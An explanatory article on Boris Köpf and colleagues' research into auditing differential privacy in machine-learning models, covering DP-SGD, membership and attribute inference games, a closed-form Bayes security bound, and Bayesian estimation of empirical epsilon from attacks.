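# Boris Köpf's work on measuring the differential privacy of trained models

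## What differential privacy promises and what Köpf and his colleagues measure

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the output of a computation on personal data can depend on any one record. In machine learning, the computation is training and the output is a model, which can otherwise reveal parts of its training data. A number called the privacy budget, ε (epsilon), sets the limit, and a smaller ε makes it stricter.

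That number is hard to act on. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* that a budget of about 4, a common choice, cannot rule out membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data. They add that training with budgets this large often defeats such attacks anyway. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, raise the same concern about ε ≈ 8, which lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of about 3,000 when one record changes. A smaller ε lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, they cite a best accuracy of 60% at ε ≈ 1. Getting above 80% took ε ≈ 8, and models trained without differential privacy exceed 99%.

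A practitioner who has only the proven bound on ε must therefore either give up accuracy for protection the model may not need, or pick a larger ε and guess how much protection it gives. Boris Köpf, a researcher at Microsoft, co-wrote two papers that try to remove the guesswork.

### The guarantee and the training method

Take a training algorithm M and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

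Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities come from the random choices made during training. The slack δ is a small constant, 10⁻⁵ in the experiments of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues. If both ε and δ were zero, training on either dataset would produce exactly the same distribution of models, and nobody could learn anything about the differing record from the model.

Adjacency is the rule for which datasets count as differing in one record, and it varies between papers. Modi and colleagues let D′ have one record more or fewer than D. In both of Köpf's papers, D′ instead has one record of D replaced by another, which keeps the size fixed. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an ε proved under the first rule can as much as double under the second, and values of ε are comparable only under the same rule.

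The usual way to get the guarantee is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) describes one step of the algorithm. It draws a random batch, including each record with probability p, the sampling rate. For every record in the batch, it computes a gradient g, the direction in which the model's weights should move to reduce the error on that record. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, the clipping norm, by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C). It then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, where σ is the noise multiplier. Finally, it divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and moves the weights by the result times a learning rate. After T steps, it outputs the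 model.

Clipping limits how much one record can contribute to the sum of gradients, and noise obscures that contribution. With C = 1 and σ = 2, a record whose raw gradient has length 5 shifts the sum by at most 1, while the noise in that direction has standard deviation 2. Someone who observes that step gets weak evidence about whether the record was included, but training takes thousands of steps, and the evidence accumulates.

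An accountant is the software that adds them up. It takes σ, p, T and a chosen δ, and returns the ε that the whole run guarantees. Abadi and colleagues published DP-SGD and its first accountant together in 2016. According to Cherubin and colleagues, the best current accountants are exact apart from a small numerical error. An accountant needs no information about the data, the architecture or the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), because clipping enforces the cap whatever they are. Its ε therefore covers even the worst possible dataset and record.

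### Membership inference as a coin-flip game

Researchers write an attack as a game so that they can measure it. In the version that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues use, the attacker chooses a base dataset and two other records, z₀ and z₁. A challenger secretly flips a fair coin, adds z₁ to the base dataset on heads or z₀ on tails, trains a model on the result and gives the model to the attacker. The attacker then guesses how the coin landed. If z₁ is the record of interest, it is a member of the training set when the coin lands heads and a non-member otherwise.

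Their worked example has 200 rounds, evenly split:

| | Attacker guesses "member" | Attacker guesses "non-member" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member (100 rounds) | 65 | 35 | FNR = 0.35 |
| Non-member (100 rounds) | 25 | 75 | FPR = 0.25 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of members that the attacker calls non-members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. The attacker is right in 140 rounds of 200, or 70%. Someone guessing without the model would be right 50% of the time. Advantage is the gain over guessing, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which here gives (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. With a fair coin, advantage equals 1 − FNR − FPR.

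Advantage is easy to read, but it doesn't show how often an attack is wrong when it answers "member". An attack with an FPR of 0.01 and an FNR of 0.58 has an advantage of 0.41, nearly the same as the attack in the table. Over the same 200 rounds, it would identify 42 members correctly and one wrongly, whereas the attack in the table is wrong in 25 of the 90 cases where it answers "member". The low-FPR attack is much worse for the people concerned. This is why many researchers also report how many members an attack finds at a fixed, low FPR.

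Humphries and colleagues proved that an attacker's advantage in this game against an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). With δ negligible, this bound is 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.96 at ε = 4 and above 0.999 at ε = 8. So at ε = 4 the guarantee still allows an attacker to guess the coin correctly 98% of the time. Some (ε, δ)-private algorithms do leak that much, but we cannot tell from the general formula whether a particular DP-SGD run does.

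### Two kinds of attacker

Accountants assume a training-time attacker, who sees the model after every step. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, because the hints from separate steps are easiest to add up if each step is visible. It also fits some real systems, such as federated learning, where several parties train a model together and exchange updates. But companies train most public models in private, then publish the weights or sell access through an interface. A final-model attacker has access only to the finished model, and can either inspect it in full (white-box access) or query it (black-box access).

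One would expect the final-model attacker to do worse, because a record that enters the batch early leaves a trace in the weights and every later step adds fresh noise on top of it. Theorists have proved that this later noise improves privacy for convex problems, whose loss has no separate valleys. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the evidence there is mixed.

The accountant's ε is close to the true privacy loss against a training-time attacker, who sees every update. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes attacks of this kind that nearly reach ε on natural datasets. Attacks that used only the finished model long fell well short of it, partly because the attacks were weak. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) started training from deliberately bad initial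 weights and audited models with a proven ε of 10. On 1,000-record samples, their black-box attacks implied an ε of 7.21 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 6.95 for CIFAR-10. On the full datasets, the figures were 6.48 and 4.96.

A general theorem can't close the rest of the gap either. In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) constructed a loss function that writes the evidence from every step into the next set of weights, so that the last model leaks exactly as much as the whole sequence. Nobody would train with such a function, but DP-SGD's guarantee has to hold for it. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) came closer to ordinary training by letting the attacker choose the gradients that a record contributes. When those gradients entered at every step, hiding the intermediate models gave no extra privacy. When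 they entered only at some steps, a specially built loss still let the attacker reach the proven limit if batches were large relative to the noise, but there was strong evidence of a real privacy gain if batches were small. Since DP-SGD samples its batches, a record normally enters only some steps. A proof against the training-time attacker may therefore overstate the risk from the final-model attacker, by an amount that nobody can yet calculate in general.

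Cherubin and colleagues tried to calculate it and report that they failed. Once a record changes the weights, it affects the gradients of all the other records from then on, and an attacker who cannot see the intermediate weights may still detect that indirect influence. They tried to bound the influence but got nothing useful, because a full run uses almost every record at some point.

The attacker's knowledge of the other records also matters. In the formal game, he knows or even picks all of them. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) models an attacker who knows only the distribution the records came from. His uncertainty about the records acts as additional noise, which helps explain why models trained at a large ε can resist real attacks.

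### From processors to trained models

Köpf studied processors before he turned to machine learning. His 2007 doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich was about side channels, which are ways a program reveals secrets other than through its output, such as through its running time. His publication list shows more than a decade of work on measuring such leaks, many of them through processor caches. The first paper on differential privacy in the list, written with Gilles Barthe in 2011, presents information-theoretic bounds. Santiago Zanella-Béguelin co-wrote a paper on the subject with him in 2012. Köpf left a tenured post at the IMDEA Software Institute for Microsoft in November 2018. His Microsoft profile page now lists him as a Senior Principal Researcher who tracks information flow in "microarchitecture and machine learning systems".

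An early result of the move was *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2019), a study of language models that companies update with new text. Köpf was one of its eight authors, and it appeared at a conference in 2020. In the attack it describes, the attacker queries a model before and after an update and looks for the phrases whose probability rose most. In one test, the team trained a small model on 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 newsgroup messages added. Given the prompt "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. The phrase occurred six times in the messages and never in the Reddit data. When the team searched the updated model alone, the phrase was not among the top 10,000 results. The same comparison can expose data that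 a user wanted removed, if a company deletes the data and releases a retrained model.

The same team tested differential privacy as a defence on a model whose training data contained 50 copies of a planted phrase. The search no longer found the phrase at ε = 5 or at ε = 111, a privacy budget that guarantees practically nothing. This is weak evidence of protection beyond the proof, because accuracy at predicting the next word had fallen from about 23% to 12% and 13%, and the models were mainly producing the most common words. The guarantee also applied only to single sequences; for a group of 50, the budget is multiplied by 50.

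Researchers were meanwhile defining attacks in slightly different ways. To make the definitions comparable, Köpf and seven colleagues wrote a survey, *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022; the title is short for "systematization of knowledge", and the paper appeared at a conference in 2023). *SoK* defines five privacy risks as games between a challenger and an attacker and proves which kinds of protection imply which others. The five include membership inference and the game behind differential privacy, which is membership inference with the attacker choosing the data.

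Small details of a game can distort the measurement. Suppose that one record makes up half of a population, and that the challenger never presents a training record as a non-member. The common record is almost certainly in the training set, so an attacker who answers "member" for that record and "non-member" for every other gets an advantage of about one half without looking at the model.

The processor work and the privacy work use the same mathematical model, the channel, which is a table giving the probability of each observation for each secret. For a side channel, the secret may be a cryptographic key and the observation a running time. For DP-SGD, the secret is the challenger's coin flip and the observation is the model or series of models. The amount of leakage depends on how much the observations for heads differ from those for tails. Cherubin and colleagues use the term "channel"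 themselves. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues describe a statistical test between two hypotheses, which is equivalent when the secret is a single coin flip.

Researchers can find out how much a channel leaks by working it out from the program's description, or by running the program many times and counting how often an attacker guesses right. Köpf's two papers take one approach each. Zanella-Béguelin and Lukas Wutschitz share first authorship of the nine-author paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023; the 2022 preprint lists Shruti Tople as a third joint main author. Giovanni Cherubin is the corresponding author of the six-author paper published at the USENIX Security conference in 2024.

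The USENIX paper gives a formula that uses σ, p and T to bound the success of every training-time attacker, up to an approximation error, before any training takes place. The bound is expressed as Bayes security, which is one minus the attacker's largest possible advantage. It extends to attribute inference, where the attacker guesses a hidden field of a known record. In the ICML paper, Köpf and his colleagues train models, attack them, and compute an empirical ε from the number of errors, with a credible interval to show how uncertain it is.

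The formula covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it assumes an attacker who watches the training. Practitioners can fit the estimate to the attacker they actually fear, but it measures only how well the attack they tried worked. For example, Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that drops suspicious-looking records during training and leaves the proven ε unchanged. Standard attacks on the filtered models then implied an ε near zero. Either the filter protects far better than can be proven, or the attacks miss leaks that other attacks would find, and the estimate alone can't show which is true.

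## Choosing the noise before training with a closed-form bound

A practitioner has to set the noise multiplier σ before training starts. They can use the formula from Cherubin and colleagues to choose σ for a target level of risk without computing ε first.

The formula bounds Bayes security, β*. In the coin-flip game, advantage compares the attacker with someone who is right half the time, but real attackers may start with better information. If only one record in ten is a member, someone who always answers "non-member" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing from the model. The general definition of advantage therefore subtracts what the attacker could achieve without the model:

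Adv = (success with the model − success without it) / (1 − success without it).

β* is one minus the largest value of Adv over all priors, where a prior is the attacker's initial belief about how likely each secret is. At β* = 1 nothing leaks. For a fair coin flip, the best attacker is right with probability 1 − β*/2, so β* = 0.9 allows 55%.

### From noisy gradients to an error function

The proof first removes the dependence on the attacker's prior. Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes Security*, proved that the attacker's advantage is largest when the prior assigns probability one half to each of the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart, so it is enough to study two worst-case records. They also proved that β* equals one minus the total variation distance between the output distributions for those two secrets. This distance is the largest difference between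 the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

Cherubin and colleagues then make the attacker stronger. At each step, he sees the target record's clipped gradient plus the noise instead of the updated weights. He knows the other records, so he could add their gradients and reconstruct the weights. He can therefore do at least as well as the original attacker, so any limit on his success applies to both.

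At each step, the attacker sees noise centred on the record's gradient with probability p, and noise centred on zero otherwise. Over T steps, the record can be present or absent in 2^T patterns, so the whole series follows a mixture of 2^T Gaussians. Nobody has a tight formula for the distance between two such mixtures. Cherubin and colleagues replace each mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same spread, σC, and is centred on p times the gradient, the record's average contribution.

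The distance between two Gaussians of equal spread s, with centres d apart, is erf(d/(2√2·s)). Here erf is the error function: erf(x/√2) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies within x standard deviations of its mean. Clipping keeps two gradients within 2C of each other at every step, hence within 2C√T over the whole run, and the factor p shrinks this to 2pC√T. Substituting gives the membership bound:

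β* ≥ 1 − erf(p√T/(√2σ)) − O(√(pT)/σ).

The clipping norm C has cancelled out. The last term limits the error from swapping mixtures for single Gaussians, up to a constant.

### Two worked settings

Suppose an application requires β* ≥ 0.98, so that an attacker guesses a fair coin flip correctly at most 51% of the time, and training will take 5,000 steps. Ignoring the error term and solving for p gives p = σ·√2·erf⁻¹(0.02)/√5,000 ≈ 0.00035σ. With 100,000 records and σ = 2, this allows batches of about 70 records, or 3.5 passes over the data.

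Cherubin and colleagues used the same relation to set the noise for Purchase, a dataset of 197,324 customers' shopping records. They wanted β* = 0.9 after 20 epochs (passes over the data) with batches of 512. The sampling rate is 512/197,324 ≈ 0.0026, and 20 epochs take about 7,700 steps, so p√T ≈ 0.228. Dividing by √2·erf⁻¹(0.1) ≈ 0.126 gives σ ≈ 1.8, which matches the value they report. For Adult, a dataset of 32,561 US census records, they report σ = 3.51 with batches of 256. Using the full dataset would give about 3.2. Their figure is consistent with a training set of roughly 26,300 records, so they may have held back a fifth of the data for testing.

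Cherubin and colleagues also host a web calculator that applies the formula to any settings. A privacy accountant takes far longer for each setting, which matters when someone wants to try hundreds. Once training is under way, the formula saves little time.

### How well the approximation holds

Cherubin and colleagues checked the formula against an accountant, which can compute the smallest δ for which a run is (0, δ)-differentially private. With ε = 0, δ is the most that the probability of any event can change, which is the total variation distance again, so β* = 1 − δ. At p = 0.001 and σ of at least 1, the two values of β* differed by at most about 0.01 up to 50 epochs, and by about 0.02 at 100. Below σ = 1 the error was large, and they advise against using the formula there. The accountant also failed to produce a bound in one low-noise case, at p = 0.0001 and σ = 0.5.

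The theorem offers much less support. The paper doesn't work out the constant in the error term, but it follows from the proof in the appendix, which shows that each mixture lies within √(pT(1−p))/(2σ) of its Gaussian. There are two mixtures, so the whole term is √(pT(1−p))/σ. Since pT is the number of epochs, the error term is about 2.5 for the Purchase run, with 20 epochs and σ = 1.8, and about 1.3 for the Adult run. β* cannot be negative, so a lower bound of 0.9 − 2.5 gives no information. Reducing the term to 0.01 at 20 epochs would require σ ≈ 450. For settings that people actually use, the evidence for the formula is the numerical comparison with the accountant.

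A further calculation that is not in the paper accounts for the size and direction of the errors. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) applies the central limit theorem to DP-SGD: over many steps, the evidence adds up to that of telling apart two Gaussians with standard deviation 1. When the datasets differ by an added or removed record, their centres are p√T·√(e^(1/σ²) − 1) apart. Cherubin and colleagues use substitution instead, and *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy* (2024) states the worst case for one step under that rule. With probability p, one record pushes the noisy gradient by +C and its replacement pushes it by −C; otherwise both leave it at zero. The same argument applied to this pair gives a separation of 2p√T·√sinh(1/σ²), where sinh x = (e^x − e^(−x))/2, and therefore

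β* ≈ 1 − erf(p√T·√sinh(1/σ²)/√2).

The central-limit estimate is the closed-form bound without its error term and with 1/σ replaced by √sinh(1/σ²). The two terms differ by half a percent at σ = 2, 8% at σ = 1 and 36% at σ = 0.7. With p = 0.001 and σ = 1, the values of β* differ by 0.015 at 50 epochs and 0.020 at 100, in line with the errors that Cherubin and colleagues measured. Because √sinh(1/σ²) is always larger than 1/σ, the closed-form formula tends to understate the risk. At σ = 0.7 and 50 epochs, it gives an attacker's advantage of 0.25, compared with 0.34 from the central-limit estimate. The central-limit estimate is no guarantee either, since it holds in the limit of many steps and also becomes less reliable as σ falls.

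Other work agrees on where the formula should hold. According to *Subsampling is not Magic* (2024), a long run with sampling rate p and noise σ behaves in the limit like one that uses every record at every step with noise σ/p, and the formula is exact for that full-batch run. The comparison fails at low noise. The closed-form bound has no threshold for σ, but *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that in one epoch of M steps, DP-SGD cannot bring the worst-case attacker arbitrarily close to guessing unless σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M), about 0.27 for 1,000 steps.

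### Translating β* into ε and into error rates

In *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) prove the inequality that links ε to advantage from two known consequences of (ε, δ)-differential privacy: FPR + e^ε·FNR ≥ 1 − δ, and the same inequality with FPR and FNR swapped. Adding them gives (FPR + FNR)(1 + e^ε) ≥ 2(1 − δ). Since advantage is 1 − FPR − FNR, rearranging gives the limit quoted earlier, Adv ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

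Bounding an attacker's advantage through ε gives a much looser bound than calculating it directly. On Adult, an accountant gave ε ≈ 0.5 when β* was about 0.9. From ε = 0.5 alone, the inequality allows an advantage of 0.24, or 62% correct guesses, whereas the direct calculation allows 0.10, or 55%.

Cherubin and colleagues also solve the inequality for ε to get a quick estimate. Substituting Adv = 1 − β* gives ε ≥ ln((2 − 2δ − β*)/β*). For β* = 0.9 and a negligible δ, this is ε ≥ 0.20, well under the accountant's 0.5. If some attacker does have an advantage of 0.1, no ε below 0.20 can be valid, but the estimate gives no upper bound on ε and so can't certify a privacy guarantee. For example, a program that publishes a record in the clear 1% of the time and otherwise outputs nothing has a β* of 0.99, which gives ε ≥ 0.02. Yet no finite ε holds for it at any δ below 0.01. β* does certify a guarantee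 with ε = 0 and δ = 1 − β*, but for β* = 0.9 that δ is 0.1, thousands of times larger than anyone would accept in an ordinary privacy statement.

β* is also a blunt guide to attacks with few false positives. If a record is no more likely to be a member than not, the share of members that an attack finds is at most FPR + 1 − β*. Cherubin and colleagues compared this limit with the best possible attack for p = 0.0001, σ = 2 and 50 epochs. At an FPR of 0.1 the limit was 0.128 and the best attack reached 0.113. At an FPR of 0.01 the figures were 0.038 and 0.012, so the limit was three times too high. The attack that gains most from DP-SGD's noise has an FPR near 0.5, but β* alone can't exclude an attack that gains just as much at an FPR of 0.01.

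All of these limits assume that the attacker targets one record whose presence is independent of the others. Humphries and colleagues tested cases where records are related, for example when every member is a patient from one region and every non-member comes from elsewhere. The attacker can then learn from the related records, which differential privacy does not hide. When the researchers used a clustering algorithm to split the data into members and non-members, ordinary attacks could identify members perfectly, even on models trained with differential privacy.

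### Attribute inference

Membership in a dataset is sometimes public. Cherubin and colleagues give the example of a census, where everyone knows that people took part but their answers are private. The threat there is attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses one hidden field.

No proof can guarantee for every model that inferring one field of a record is harder than membership inference. One would expect it to be harder, since two versions of a record that differ only in age should produce similar gradients. But a contrived model could produce gradients of length C in opposite directions for two values of the field. The two versions would then be as easy to tell apart as two unrelated records, and the membership bound would be the best available.

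The attribute bound therefore uses measurements from the actual training run. At each step, the modified algorithm takes every record in the batch, tries every possible value of the sensitive field, and computes the clipped gradient for each. R_t is the largest distance between two such gradients for the same record. With R as the list of these values over all steps and ‖R‖ as its length,

β* ≥ 1 − erf(p‖R‖/(2√2·σC)) − O(√(pT)/σ).

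If R_t were 2C at every step, this would be the membership bound again. Smaller distances give a better one.

The method adds considerable computation because the number of gradients grows with the number of values the sensitive field can take, and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of that number. In the Adult dataset, the sensitive field was age, which takes 73 values. A faster version measures how far each gradient lies from their average and doubles the largest distance, which cuts the added computation by about a factor of ten.

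Doubling can only overestimate the true largest distance, so on the same run the approximate analysis should always give a lower, more cautious β* than the full one. The paper makes this point, but the values it prints after 20 epochs are 0.945 for the full analysis and 0.950 for the approximate one, which is the reverse. The gap is small, and the two figures may have been swapped or may come from separate training runs.

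Publishing the resulting β* can leak membership. R_t is a maximum over the batch, so a single unusual record can determine it, and someone who knows what value that record would produce can tell whether the record was in the batch. Cherubin and colleagues recommend keeping β* private if membership is also a concern. They consider it safe to publish if only the attribute is secret, because the calculation covers every possible value of the attribute and, for given model weights, its result does not depend on the true one.

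They trained small networks on both datasets for 30 epochs and computed the two bounds for the most accurate models:

| Dataset | Model accuracy | β*, attribute | β*, membership | Attacker success, attribute | Attacker success, membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (age) | 83% | 0.93 | 0.88 | 53% | 56% |
| Purchase (one item bought or not) | 73% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 51% | 57% |

The success rates are for a choice between two equally likely answers. At a false positive rate of 10%, an attacker could identify at most 11% of the customers who bought the Purchase item and at most 23% of members. The team calculated these limits without the error term and did not attack the models. The results also cover only one field in each of two tables. Still, they show that someone who needs to protect only the attribute could train with less noise than the membership bound requires.

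### When the attacker sees only the finished model

All these bounds assume an attacker who watches training. Cherubin and colleagues tried to derive a bound for an attacker who sees only the final model, but failed because a record, once used, indirectly influences every later step. The chance that training has already used a given record is about 63% after one epoch and 95% after three, so nearly every step counts as affected and the bound becomes trivial. They suspect that progress would require estimating how strongly one record changes the gradients of others, which means making assumptions about the model.

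Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, make such an assumption. They pretend that the loss is linear, so that a record's gradient never changes and has no effect on other gradients. The final model is then a sum of gradients and noise, and all that matters is how often training used the record. The attacker has to distinguish Gaussian noise of variance σ²T from the same noise plus a binomial count, the number of times the record came up in T draws with probability p. From this one can compute an ε exactly. For real networks it is only a heuristic, and Steinke and colleagues compared it with the accountant's ε and with the ε implied by actual attacks:

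| Model | Batch size | Accountant's ε | Heuristic ε | ε implied by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, a language model, fine-tuned on chat data | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |

Smaller batches sharply raised the accountant's ε and barely moved the other two. If the heuristic is right, practitioners who use huge batches to get a respectable ε may be doing so only because of an artefact of the proof. The attacks don't refute the heuristic, but their results are too far below it to confirm it. Steinke and colleagues also built cases where the leakage exceeds the heuristic. Some exceed it only slightly. With a quadratic penalty on the weights, for example, ε was 2.27 and the heuristic gave 2.22. In others, they designed the model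 and data so that the final weights stored the whole training history, and the leakage rose to the accountant's ε. They regard such cases as highly artificial.

### Setting the noise from the risk

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, also choose noise by attack risk but drop the Gaussian approximation. They search for the smallest σ that meets a chosen risk target, using a privacy accountant's exact calculation for each candidate σ. The search takes about a minute for 10,000 steps of DP-SGD, so the closed-form bound is now useful mainly for quick exploration. For the same limit on advantage, their method needed up to 3.5 times less noise than choosing an ε and converting it to advantage.

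They also give a reason not to set noise by advantage alone, and name Cherubin and colleagues' paper among those that limit advantage. A σ that just meets an advantage target is lower than one chosen through ε, and the reduction can help precisely the attacks that make few false accusations. For a target advantage of 0.5, the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1 could rise by about 30 percentage points with a worst-case algorithm, though the increase can be much smaller with Gaussian noise. They recommend fixing the highest acceptable share of members found at a chosen low FPR and solving for σ. In a test where GPT-2, a small language model, classified the sentiment of sentences, this raised accuracy by 18 percentage points over choosing σ through ε at the same risk.

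Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, extend the method beyond membership. They prove that if an attacker could guess a secret with probability b without the model, the probability of guessing it with the model is at most the share of members that the best membership attack finds at an FPR of b. For the state-level release of the 2020 US census, which has ε = 10.6, this limits the attacker's gain to 52 percentage points in the worst case. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the limit is below 0.001 points. The limit depends heavily on b, and they warn that an organisation could make a release look safe by assuming that the attacker knows too little beforehand.

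## Estimating the privacy budget from attacks on trained models

After choosing the noise, a practitioner can train models, attack them and measure how much they leak. The method that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues published at ICML has five steps:

1. Find vulnerable records. Train a few hundred "shadow" models on random splits of the data, attack each one, and keep the records whose membership the attack guesses most accurately.
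2. Train a fresh set of models. For each one, flip a coin to decide whether a chosen record goes into the training data.
3. Attack each fresh model. The attack returns a score, which is higher when the record looks more like a member.
4. Choose a threshold above which a score counts as "member", and count the false positives and false negatives.
5. Work out which values of ε fit those counts.

The team's experiments used LiRA, a black-box attack that compares a model's loss on a record with the losses of shadow models trained with and without that record. They trained 512 shadow models and drew each of 1,024 samples from a separate model, so one estimate took about 1,500 training runs.

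The substitution rule for adjacency described earlier applies only to the 2022 preprint. The ICML version uses the add-or-remove rule.

### From error rates to ε

For a given ε and δ, the privacy region is the set of FPR and FNR pairs that the guarantee allows. Its lower edge comes from the two inequalities used earlier, FPR + e^ε·FNR ≥ 1 − δ and FNR + e^ε·FPR ≥ 1 − δ. Its upper edge comes from the same inequalities with FPR and FNR replaced by 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR, because an attacker who is wrong too often could reverse his guesses. The region grows with ε. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when the error rates of every attack, on every pair of adjacent datasets, fall inside the region.

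A single attack outside the region therefore rules out that ε. For an attack that beats guessing, the smallest ε whose region contains its error rates is

ε̂ = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }.

The earlier 200-round example had 35 false negatives, 65 true positives, 25 false positives and 75 true negatives. With δ = 0.05, the two terms are ln(0.70/0.35) ≈ 0.69 and ln(0.60/0.25) ≈ 0.88, so the empirical ε is 0.88. But 200 rounds only approximate the true error rates, so the estimate needs a range.

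Earlier audits used Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are computed from the exact binomial distribution and contain the true rate with at least the stated probability. To get 95% confidence in ε, an auditor computes a 97.5% interval for each rate, then takes the smallest and largest ε̂ consistent with both intervals. In the example, this gives a range of 0.295 to 1.489.

That range is wider than the auditor's chosen confidence level requires. The two intervals form a rectangle in the plane of FNR and FPR, and the extreme values of ε̂ lie at its corners, where both rates are at their limits together. This is much less likely than either rate being at its limit alone. The range also covers many pairs of rates outside the rectangle, because they give an ε̂ between the same extremes. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues calculated that a similar rectangle contains slightly more than 95% of the probability,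 while the band of pairs between its two extreme values of ε̂ contains 99.8%.

They instead compute a probability distribution for ε̂ directly. They start with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), for each error rate, a standard choice when little is known in advance. After k errors in N trials, the distribution becomes Beta(1/2 + k, 1/2 + N − k). In the example, that is Beta(35.5, 65.5) for the FNR and Beta(25.5, 75.5) for the FPR. Members and non-members come from separate training runs, so the joint density is the product of the two densities.

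The probability that ε̂ is at most some value ε is then the integral of this density over the privacy region for ε. Numerical integration gives the values of ε at which this probability reaches 2.5% and 97.5%. They bound a 95% credible interval of 0.522 to 1.268, which is 38% narrower than the Clopper-Pearson range. Separate Jeffreys intervals for each rate give 0.321 to 1.456, so most of the gain comes from treating the rates jointly. The preprint labels the same credible interval as 90%, but its width is consistent with the 95% stated in the ICML version.

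### Results on images and text

In a simulation of an attack with both error rates at 40%, the joint method needed just over 500 samples to estimate ε̂ to within 0.15 at 90% confidence, while Clopper-Pearson intervals needed about 1,500. Each sample is a trained model, so the joint method reduces the number of models to train by about two thirds.

The team then attacked two kinds of classifier. One was a small image network trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. The other was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, which they fine-tuned to label the sentiment of sentences in a dataset called SST-2. At ε = 8, the image network reached 65% accuracy, compared with 71% without differential privacy; RoBERTa reached 90%, compared with 93%. The table gives 90% intervals for the most vulnerable records, with δ = 10⁻⁵:

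| Model | Clopper-Pearson | Separate Jeffreys intervals | Joint posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no differential privacy | 1.8 to 5.3 | 1.9 to 5.0 | 2.2 to 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, proven ε = 8 | 0.23 to 7.7 | 0.43 to 6.0 | 1.1 to 5.0 |
| SST-2, no differential privacy | 0 to ∞ | 3.57 to ∞ | 4.0 to 9.2 |
| SST-2, proven ε = 8 | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | 0.12 to 8.5 |

The joint interval for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 is 48% narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval and suggests that this attack extracts less than the proven maximum. The SST-2 interval is largely inconclusive because it runs from almost no leakage to slightly above the proven maximum.

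### How the estimate can mislead

The upper end of an interval applies only to the attack that produced it. Modi and colleagues point out that finding the true ε would take the best possible combination of dataset, record and test, which auditors cannot always find. The CIFAR-10 models trained without differential privacy have no proven ε, yet their interval ends at 4.5 and lies entirely inside the interval for the private models. From these figures alone, a practitioner could not tell whether differential privacy had reduced the leakage.

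The prior also affects the credible interval, most of all when the attack reveals almost nothing about membership. In one CIFAR-10 test in the preprint, the attack classified all 1,000 records as members, which reveals nothing about the model. The Clopper-Pearson interval for ε was therefore 0 to infinity, but the credible interval was 0.098 to 5.9. When δ is tiny, the region for ε = 0 is a thin strip around the line FPR + FNR = 1. The prior gives that strip almost no probability, so the lower end of the credible interval is above zero regardless of the attack's results.

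This affects the example on the ICML paper's first page, an interval of 0.15 to 6.4 for CIFAR-10 models with a proven ε of 10. The preprint reports the same interval for the same kind of model and gives the error counts. Of the 1,000 records tested, 513 were non-members. The attack correctly identified one of these, and it called the other 999 records members. Almost the whole interval comes from the prior. Users of the method should read the error counts alongside the interval and should not take a lower end near 0.1 as evidence of a leak.

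The choice of threshold can push the lower end up further. With N samples there are N + 1 possible thresholds. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compute a lower bound for each and keep the largest, which favours thresholds that look good by luck. They describe no correction for this.

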